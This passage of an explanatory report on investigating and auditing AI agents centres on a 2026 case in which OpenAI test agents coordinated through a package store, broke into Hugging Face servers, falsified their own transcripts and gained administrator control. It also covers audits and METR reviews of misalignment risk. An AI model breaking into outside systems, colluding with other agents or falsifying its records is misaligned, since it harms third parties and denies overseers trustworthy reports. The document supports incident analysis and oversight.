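Nugteren wants the AI Office to explain when providers must investigate together and what they must share, and to test the arrangements in voluntary pilots first. Researchers, civil society groups and users should also be able to notify the authorities of a suspected incident. The AI Act already lets anyone complain about an infringement, but in the diabetes case nobody may have broken a rule. California's law is more open, because it has the Office of Emergency Services accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public.

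In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence about the same attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that their own test agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

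The companies made the connection through details both had recorded. An incident report should therefore include identifiers, such as account names, server names and file fingerprints, that other organisations can search for in their own logs.

### How about 1,200 isolated agents came to work together

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI research organisations.

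OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which left many agents with an impossible task.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. But they all fetched software from the same package store, where they could see one another's activity. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the store. More than 50 agents found this improvised message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through it.

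Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without completing their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had no such check, so submitting the flags would have worked. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the nonexistent check. AI Village's four agents had also wasted time because of a false belief, but their search harmed nobody outside the group.

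The agents on the board divided the work. One sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents that had little budget left and persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results but teach the group something.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. The next morning, agents discovered a way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds dropped their other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they wanted to help the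 group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked, more than stealing answers. Many agents were sure that their tasks had no solution, so an answer key would have been of little use to them. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' expectation that Hugging Face might hold solutions. If Wijk and colleagues are right, locking away the answers would have done little to prevent the incident, but removing the impossible tasks might have helped.

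The group reached several goals that the investigators thought a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. That makes the episode a clear case of emergent multi-agent behaviour, although parts of it were foreseeable. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some safeguards switched off for the test.

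### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They also questioned nine of the company's researchers.

The investigators' evidence improved with each visit. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, so nearly every agent in the sample would look like an attacker. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. After removing the overlap, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

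To check how complete this collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity. Any investigator can use this check when a company supplies the records.

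Several things were still missing:

- messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, for example through outside file-sharing services
- parts of many transcripts, which disappeared when an agent's environment reset or which were cut off early
- the exact time of each action, which the investigators had to estimate and could check against only 20 known times
- the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which was outside the agreed scope
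- the main model itself, which OpenAI had locked away and which its own researchers could not run either

OpenAI set the period under review, agreed to seven questions, and excluded its own safeguards and its response to the incident from the investigation. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, given that agents had gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's systems. The objection is fair for the incident as a whole but weaker against the findings on collaboration, for which the investigators had nearly all the relevant records.

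A second weakness is that the three investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They could not have read 1,300 long transcripts themselves in six days. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but one missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the AI's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

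Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies, but are not confident they would have caught one. The number of agents and messages is therefore better established than the agents' motives, which the investigators judged partly from excerpts the AI chose. They could have reduced the problem by having a model from another company read a sample of the same transcripts, although two models can miss the same things.

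OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased the rest, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state at the start of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but without the statement they would have had no idea how much was missing.

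### Falsified transcripts

About 7% of the transcripts were false in places because agents had found a way to make the record differ from what they had done. An automated search found 96 such transcripts, but it missed some known cases, so the true number is probably higher. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts.

The falsifications that the investigators found were all small and easy to recognise, and most were harmless tests of whether the method worked. In these cases, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The finding is still serious for anyone who relies on such records, because a more skilful falsification might have left no trace. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that they missed one, because they would have expected to find some attempts of intermediate skill too.

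A similar doubt applies to the message board, whose contents OpenAI copied on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. The investigators saw no agent succeed in deleting a message, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI published its report on the same day, 26 August. It is 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report concentrates on how the agents got in and how the company responded, but it also covers the months before the attack, which the outside analysts barely examined.

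| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the package store, asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store; around this time, an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test and its message board; they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store fails under the agents' activity; staff discover that agents had taken control of it, take it offline and preserve its contents |
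| 7 July | Tests resume with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with the Hugging Face attack and begins to contain it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this record as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The company accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

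In early July, OpenAI carried out the first steps well but failed at the last. Staff stopped the compromised store, preserved the evidence and blocked the flaws that the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that agents had been communicating, even though staff had found the message board on 27 June. OpenAI therefore fixed the security flaws without treating cooperation between agents as a separate risk. The agents created another board about a day after the restart, and they got out through a different flaw.

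Stopping the agents was also difficult. On 20 July, staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job running on that family of models had been shut down, but six days later they found another version still in use. An organisation needs a current list of its running agents before an incident, because it will have little time to compile one afterwards.

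In response to the decision of 27 June, OpenAI has introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. No outsider has confirmed this, since Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to assess its safeguards. Both reports also draw on the same company's data, so any agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

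### California's lawsuit

It is unclear whether the incident was reportable under any of the rules in the first table. Article 73 does not apply to an internal test. The Code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI, which realised what had happened on 20 July, would have had until 25 July. But the main model was never on the market, and the Commission could not yet enforce the rules for such models.

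Most of SB 53's definition requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This exception arguably covers the falsified transcripts, because ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. But a few harmless trial runs arguably do not show a greater risk of catastrophe, in which case the exception would not apply.

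California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He calls this a public nuisance under state law, and wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he describes as risky. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta considers the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable". He also called it one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

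OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. OpenAI may be right about the industry, but its reply leaves open whether it should have stopped the tests on 27 June. The table of events above, from the company's own report, is likely to be important evidence on that question.

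The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes a separate demand by 15 states for information. It states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but the company says the main model was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. Which law applies can depend on this difference, so an incident report should state whether a model was on sale, in internal use or only under test.

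### What to change in the records

The agents communicated through a service that OpenAI had installed for downloading software. A map of who could write to what would have included this channel, and its traffic would also have exposed the agents. The relevant part of the service's store held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that, excluding the agents' messages, fewer than 5% of the entries looked like ordinary use and more than 90% related to cheating. By then, anyone who opened five entries at random would almost certainly have seen something strange.

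Every week, an employee of the hypothetical insurer could look at 20 random files from each shared folder, calendar and package store. The employee would only need to check whether each file has an obvious business purpose.

Leftover files need the same attention. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared store, and used them to regain administrator control. This could happen whether or not the earlier agents were still running. After an incident, an organisation should copy the shared store for investigators, then give the agents an empty one.

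The falsified transcripts are a reason to keep a second record in a system that agents cannot reach. For the insurer's payments, the bank's list of transfers serves this purpose. If the interaction record shows 1,850 payments on a day when the bank made 1,853, somebody should look for the other three before trusting either record. The logging software should also send out each entry immediately, with a timestamp. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received lacked some activity because environments had reset, and the investigators had to estimate when actions took place.

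Early outside access greatly helped the investigation. The outsiders arrived eight days after OpenAI's announcement, while the company was still working out what had happened, and their questions led it to assemble a much better set of transcripts. By then, OpenAI had encrypted the main model for safety, so they could not run it. A developer can contain a dangerous model and still allow it to be investigated by keeping one copy in a sealed environment where approved investigators can test it. A company that rents its model has a simpler version of this problem. The insurer's contract could require the vendor to keep Model A, version 3, available for six months after an incident, even if version 4 has replaced it.

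### Finding the root cause

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that AI companies log every incident in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and routinely investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in a May 2026 report.

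Investigators would first establish which models took part, under which conditions and safeguards, how the models' reasoning developed, whether they cooperated or deceived anyone, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for the root cause in the models' training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

The outside review of the Hugging Face incident answered most of the first part and almost none of the second. An obvious lead in OpenAI's report is that the company trained the main model while agents could already use the package store as an unplanned message board and a route to the internet. Some agents may have succeeded at training tasks by using it in these ways, and the training would then have rewarded the behaviour that later caused the attack.

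METR suggests two ways to test this. Investigators could search the training records for episodes in which agents used the board, to see how often this happened and what scores the agents received. They could also train a version of the model without those episodes and give both versions the same impossible tasks. If, to use invented figures, 60% of the original agents looked for other agents to contact and only 10% of the new ones did, the training episodes would be a likely cause.

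METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner. Few companies have the resources to investigate every incident this fully. The hypothetical insurer has no access to its model's training, so it would look for the cause of the 90 payments in its own instructions, permissions and links, and ask the vendor about the model.

Thorough investigation may also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Wijk and colleagues say they worried that a harsh report might lead other developers not to invite outsiders. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. The lawsuit makes the worry more concrete. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own publications, including its October admission that agents in internal use had been able to disable monitoring, and another company's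 lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less.

Mandatory reporting reduces this problem because a company can't gain an advantage by keeping quiet if all its competitors have to report too. The Commission does not treat a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but a claimant may still find the reported facts useful. Aviation authorities go further and let pilots report many near misses confidentially, which produces more reports, but the public learns less about each one.

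A company that stays silent also risks being exposed by its victim, which would leave it in a worse position than if it had come forward. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so it might have identified the source without OpenAI's help.

A company can settle some of these questions before anything goes wrong. The invented insurer could sign an agreement now with an outside investigator on which records the investigator may see, how soon, and what the insurer may redact. The agreement could also let the investigator publish, without the insurer's approval, one sentence stating whether the insurer removed anything important.

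## What regulators and auditors would ask to see

An auditor has to judge whether an organisation's account of its agents is true, often when nothing has visibly gone wrong, whereas an outside investigator tries to explain one failure. For each safety measure, the auditor needs to know whether it is documented, whether it works in practice, and whether it justifies the organisation's conclusion about risk.

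The hypothetical insurer, for example, requires staff to approve every payment above €1,000. A signed copy of the rule proves that it exists. To find out whether it works, an auditor can compare the bank's list of large payments with the approvals in the claims system, and check how often staff reject incorrect payments. But even if the rule worked perfectly, it would not show that losses are small, because staff would never see a thousand incorrect payments of €900.

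A policy shows only what somebody intended. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic then raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no more than "low". An auditor who read only the policy during those months would probably have found it in order, but regularly sending forbidden test requests might have revealed the gap.

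### The evidence file

The insurer can prepare for an audit by keeping an index that links each claim it makes to a document and a test. The last column of this example refers to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as the fictional health-pricing system.

| Item and claim | Document | Test the auditor can run | Sign of weakness | Law or good practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and map: "We know every agent and link" | Dated list of agents, owners, permissions and links | Compare it with the live accounts and permissions | An active account has no owner; the map shows only planned handoffs | Law for architecture and connections (Annex IV); good practice for a full grid of links |
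| Risk register: "We considered how the agents could fail together" | Current and earlier versions | Take a past failure and see what changed in the register afterwards | Every entry has the same date; each concerns a single agent | Law for risk management (Article 9); good practice for this format |
| System tests: "Fewer than 1% of claims go wrong" | Test plan, all runs, conditions set beforehand | Rerun a random part on the current version | Tests used an older model; runs are missing without a reason | Law for testing (Articles 9 and 15); good practice for planted faults and single-agent baselines |
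| Interaction records: "We can reconstruct any claim" | Logs and definitions of their fields | Rebuild a random sample of claims | Missing handoffs; several agents share an account | Law for automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26); good practice for logging every handoff |
| Reviewer performance: "People catch the agents' mistakes" | Review times, rejections, results with seeded errors | Plant errors without warning | Staff approve nearly everything within seconds | Law for competent oversight (Articles 14 and 26); good practice for measuring it |
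| Change history: "We check every change" | Dated list of changes to models, instructions, tools and links | Compare it with file dates and the vendor's release dates | A version in use does not appear on the list | Law for relevant changes by the provider (Annex IV) |
| Incidents: "We report failures and learn from them" | Incident log, including decisions not to report | Compare it with complaints and refunds | No near misses in a busy year | Law for serious incidents (Article 73); good practice for the rest |
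| Deployment decision: "The remaining risk is acceptable" | Signed decision with reasons and limits | Compare the limits with the live settings | Approval came before the test results | Law for judging the remaining risk (Article 9); good practice for naming what would reverse the decision |

The home-insurance agents are not high-risk under the AI Act, so it requires none of these items for them. But other laws overlap with the list. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for example, requires most insurers to document their IT systems and dependencies, control changes and record IT incidents.

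A gap in the inventory can also have legal consequences. Nannini and colleagues' table of common uses includes a customer-service agent that mainly has to meet transparency and data-protection rules, but can become part of a high-risk system if somebody connects it to insurance decisions. An auditor who finds such a connection missing from the inventory has reason to doubt the legal classification too.

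Auditors give more weight to records made during the work than to documents written for the audit. A risk register with 40 entries, all dated the week before the auditor's visit, is poor evidence that anyone used it to make decisions. A file with no failed tests should also raise suspicion, because the insurer's agents will have failed some.

### A worked audit

Before taking a sample, the auditor has to check that the list it will be drawn from is complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a careful search that missed a case. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, looking for security tests in which the model had broken into real outside systems. It found three incidents. To save time, it relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts in which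 Claude also had internet access. Staff found this set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering records for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier search provided, although a Claude model could overlook the same things in another Claude model's transcripts.

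Suppose the invented insurer's board hires an auditor to examine the last 30 days, when the agents completed 60,000 claims. The auditor draws 200 of these claims at random from the web server's list of submitted forms, which the agents cannot edit. A sample drawn from the interaction record could not include any claim that the logging software had missed.

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Rebuild 200 completed claims from their records | 188 are complete; 12 lack the handoff from the fraud agent to the payment agent |
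| Trace the 160 payments among them to an authorised person | 157 succeed; an employee who had changed departments approved two, and one approval came after the payment |
| Recheck 300 claims that staff had already rechecked and passed | Three are wrong |
| Stop the system without warning | The four agents stop within 20 seconds; a helper continues for 11 minutes |

**Missing handoffs.** Each of the 200 sampled claims should have three handoffs, so the auditor expects 600 and finds 588, or 98%. The 12 missing handoffs are each from a different claim, so 6% of the sampled claims have a gap. Allowing for chance, the true share for the month could be between about 3.5% and 10%, or roughly 2,000 to 6,000 claims.

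Each fraud flag in the claims folder includes the number of the running copy that made it, and all 12 came from the same copy. Staff had started it to handle a busy period and forgotten to connect it to the logging software. This pattern is more informative than the percentage because it lets the insurer list every claim that copy handled instead of estimating the number. The auditor would also ask why nobody had noticed that this agent was missing from the inventory.

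**Authority.** For payments up to €1,000, the auditor looks for a standing authorisation from the head of finance that was valid on the day. For larger payments, the auditor looks for an approval by a named employee and checks in the staff directory whether that person was authorised to approve payments at the time. The two approvals by the employee who had moved may have been correct, but they show that the insurer does not withdraw permissions promptly. The late approval is more worrying, because the payment software should have blocked the payment until it was approved.

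**The error rate.** In their daily rechecks, the insurer's staff examined 3,000 claims over the month and found 27 wrong, just below the limit of 30 at which the risk register requires a new assessment. Because the count is so close to the limit, the auditor rechecks 300 of the claims that staff passed and finds three errors. This suggests that staff missed about 30 in the whole batch, which would bring the total to about 57.

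Because this estimate is based on only three cases, the staff's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.9% of the claims they passed. Even the lowest rate would add ten errors and bring the total to 37, which is still above the limit.

At five in the morning, the auditor starts ten test claims and asks the supervisor on duty to stop the system. One helper, which the assessment agent had started to price repairs, keeps running. It cannot pay anyone, but it writes a price into the claims folder after the stop order, and an agent could use that price after a restart.

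The auditor then writes up each problem in a form that lets the insurer act on it. For the error rate, the finding could be:

| Part of the finding | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Reassess risk R-07 if more than 30 of 3,000 rechecked claims are wrong |
| Observation | Staff found 27. A second check of 300 passed claims found three more, which suggests a total of about 57 |
| Cause | Staff compare payments with the fraud agent's summary, and not with the customer's documents |
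| Effect | Managers believe that 0.9% of claims are wrong; the best estimate is 1.9% |
| Action | Use the customer's documents in every recheck, and reassess R-07 within 30 days (head of claims) |
| Follow-up | The auditor repeats the second check after three months |

In this invented case, the insurer has the documents it needs, and its controls over large payments mostly work. Its conclusion about risk does not hold, because the recheck it relies on misses about half of the errors. The auditor would advise against raising the €1,000 limit until the insurer fixes the recheck.

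A random sample gives a fair estimate of how common a problem is, but it will probably miss rare ones. The auditor should therefore also select specific cases, such as the largest payments, claims that went back and forth between two agents, and claims from the night shift. The auditor cannot use these cases to estimate an error rate for the whole system. To detect gradual change, the auditor needs the insurer's results from different months for its control claims.

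A company of this size can manage the work. If rebuilding a claim takes 15 minutes and rechecking one takes six, the two samples take 80 hours, or two weeks for one person.

### What European authorities can demand

The insurer can negotiate with an auditor it hires, but not with a regulator that uses its legal powers. Those powers depend on whether the regulator is examining a model or a system.

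Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office request from developers of general-purpose models the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If this information isn't enough, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

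Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories of the Code of Practice also send the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework without being asked, within five business days of confirming it. They keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years.

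Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office instead supervises systems from the same company as their underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. The Commission adds that enforcement depends on member states appointing national authorities and giving them enough resources.

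Under Articles 21 and 74 of the EU AI Act, a national authority can obtain a high-risk system's documentation, its automatic logs, and the data the provider used to train and test it. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests and audits have proved insufficient. Misleading answers can bring a fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

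A national authority might be the first outsider to read the file on the hypothetical health-pricing system. The provider of such a system checks its own compliance before release, and the Act does not require outside certification. If an applicant later complained, the authority could ask for documents that nobody outside the company has checked.

Because of this split between models and systems, both authorities may miss how Model A behaves in the insurer's claims folder. Article 75 partly remedies this. A national authority that cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office for help, and the AI Office has 30 days to supply what is relevant.

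When agents from two companies cause harm together, the authority may have to make separate requests to each company. Reid and colleagues conclude that no existing body is responsible for some risks between organisations.

Authorities also depend on people to report problems. The Commission has opened a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on somebody else's model. The insurer could use the third if its vendor refused to hand over documentation that the Act requires. It has no similar way to make a repair firm explain its agent, so it would have to rely on its contract with the firm.

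### What certificates cover

Some vendors will offer a certificate when the insurer asks for evidence. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates support different claims, even though they look similar in a sales brochure.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certifier checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects problems. The standard also lists controls for things like data, event logs and suppliers. An organisation chooses the controls that apply and must justify leaving any out. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit every year.

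The certifier looks at samples of real work as well as documents, but it uses them to assess the management process. The insurer could pass with a risk register that treats its four agents separately, as long as it followed its own method consistently. The certifier does not have to run the agents, plant a wrong date or find out whether three agents miss the same errors.

ISO/IEC 42001 is separate from the European quality-management standard for the AI Act, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a legal presumption that a high-risk system complies with the Act. The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded in a report cited by Nannini and colleagues that the European standards in development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

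AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops insurance for AI agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification combines a review of the vendor's controls with repeated technical tests of the agent for problems such as data leaks, false answers, unsafe tool use and vulnerability to attack. It therefore gives much more direct evidence that a control works.

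These tests apply to the agent the vendor submitted. Suppose the insurer buys a fraud agent with an AIUC-1 certificate and connects it to the claims folder. The certificate could be good evidence that the agent resists hidden instructions in a document, but it could not show how the agent responds when the insurer's intake agent uses a label in an unusual way, because the two agents were not yet connected when the testers examined the product.

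Before relying on either certificate, the insurer should ask the vendor for the full report behind it and look for the following:

- the products, offices and activities that the certificate covers
- the model version, tools and permissions that the testers used
- the number of agents that ran together, and whether any came from another vendor
- the failures that the testers found and what the vendor changed
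- the changes since the last test

If the report covers tests of only one agent, the insurer can still use it to shorten its own work. It could accept the results on leaked data and spend its testing budget on the handoffs between agents.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

Neither certificate shows whether a conclusion about risk is justified. METR's outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports do address this, and several have reached a result that seems contradictory at first.

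In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 2026. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

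Both judgements can be right because of the argument's structure. Anthropic divides its case into eight claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Another is that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. A third is that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If the evidence on capability is strong enough, the overall risk can be low even when the evidence for the other claims is weak.

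A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is misaligned, it can carry out a catastrophic plan, and safeguards fail. The reviewers can only say that the probabilities of misalignment and of safeguard failure each lie between 10% and 50%.

| Probability that the model has the ability | Lowest overall risk | Highest overall risk |
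|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 12.5% |

Reviewers can accept that the weaker model's risk is fairly low without knowing whether it is misaligned. With the same uncertainty about the stronger model, the risk could be one in eight, even though neither alignment nor safeguards are worse between the two rows.

Such a conclusion therefore applies only to the models it covers, and a more capable successor needs new evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. This doubt matters more than the rating for anyone who plans to reuse the methods next year.

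METR (2026) reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

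The conclusion was probably right, but a reader could not have established that from Anthropic's report. METR agreed with it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

In November, METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low, although the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible too, because models should cross a warning threshold well before the risk becomes high.

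The invented insurer could be in the same position. If it limits the release to 50 claims a day and staff approve every payment, its losses will be small however badly the agents work together. An auditor could agree that the risk is low and still reject the insurer's claim that its agents catch one another's mistakes. Reports should therefore rate the level of risk and the strength of the evidence separately, and name the conditions that keep the risk low. At the insurer, those would be the daily limit and the staff approvals, so a "low risk" rating should not be used to justify removing them.

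### Independence, access and redaction

An outside review is only useful if the reviewers can see the relevant evidence and are free to disagree. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team has begun receiving this access, and that SecureBio and Accenture also work as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in advanced models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

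Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that conflicts of interest would probably force METR to withdraw under the rules for accountants. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

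METR's published work partly answers this. After Gyges wrote, METR released two reviews that criticised Anthropic's evidence and one assessment that found faster acceleration than the company had reported. Evaluators who only wanted to please their host are unlikely to have written them. Also, few people understand these models well, and many of those people know one another, which helps explain the social ties.

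The point about authority is harder to answer because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR's willingness to criticise doesn't help if the company can respond by ending that access. The AI Office's power to appoint independent experts would give outside review a firmer basis, at least for models on the EU market.

Reviewers with more access can also end up publishing less of their evidence. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. For its November assessment of AI-accelerated research, METR had far more access but could not publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic made the redactions on the grounds that the information could help other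 developers move faster.

METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. This matters because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

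The October reviewers also saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Redactions can make a company's safeguards look better than they are, even when each deletion has a legitimate reason. An outside reviewer who has read both versions should say whether the public one gives a fair impression.

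METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that companies can sometimes share private material without such large gaps. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of the risks from agents inside their companies. The report includes a statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to the conclusions.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a more basic objection to talk of auditing. Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra argues that outsiders should first produce and publish much more concrete evidence, as scientists do. This would also let other people judge the evaluators, so a company could not easily use a friendly evaluator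 to avoid scrutiny. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. For example, the report on the Hugging Face attack explains its methods in an appendix but does not include the investigators' prompts.

This objection is weaker for the insurer. An auditor can test in two weeks whether fewer than 1% of claims go wrong, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. The insurer's statement that its agents are "safe and well supervised" would be as hard to audit as any statement from an AI company. The insurer should replace such statements with ones that give a rate, a period and a limit.

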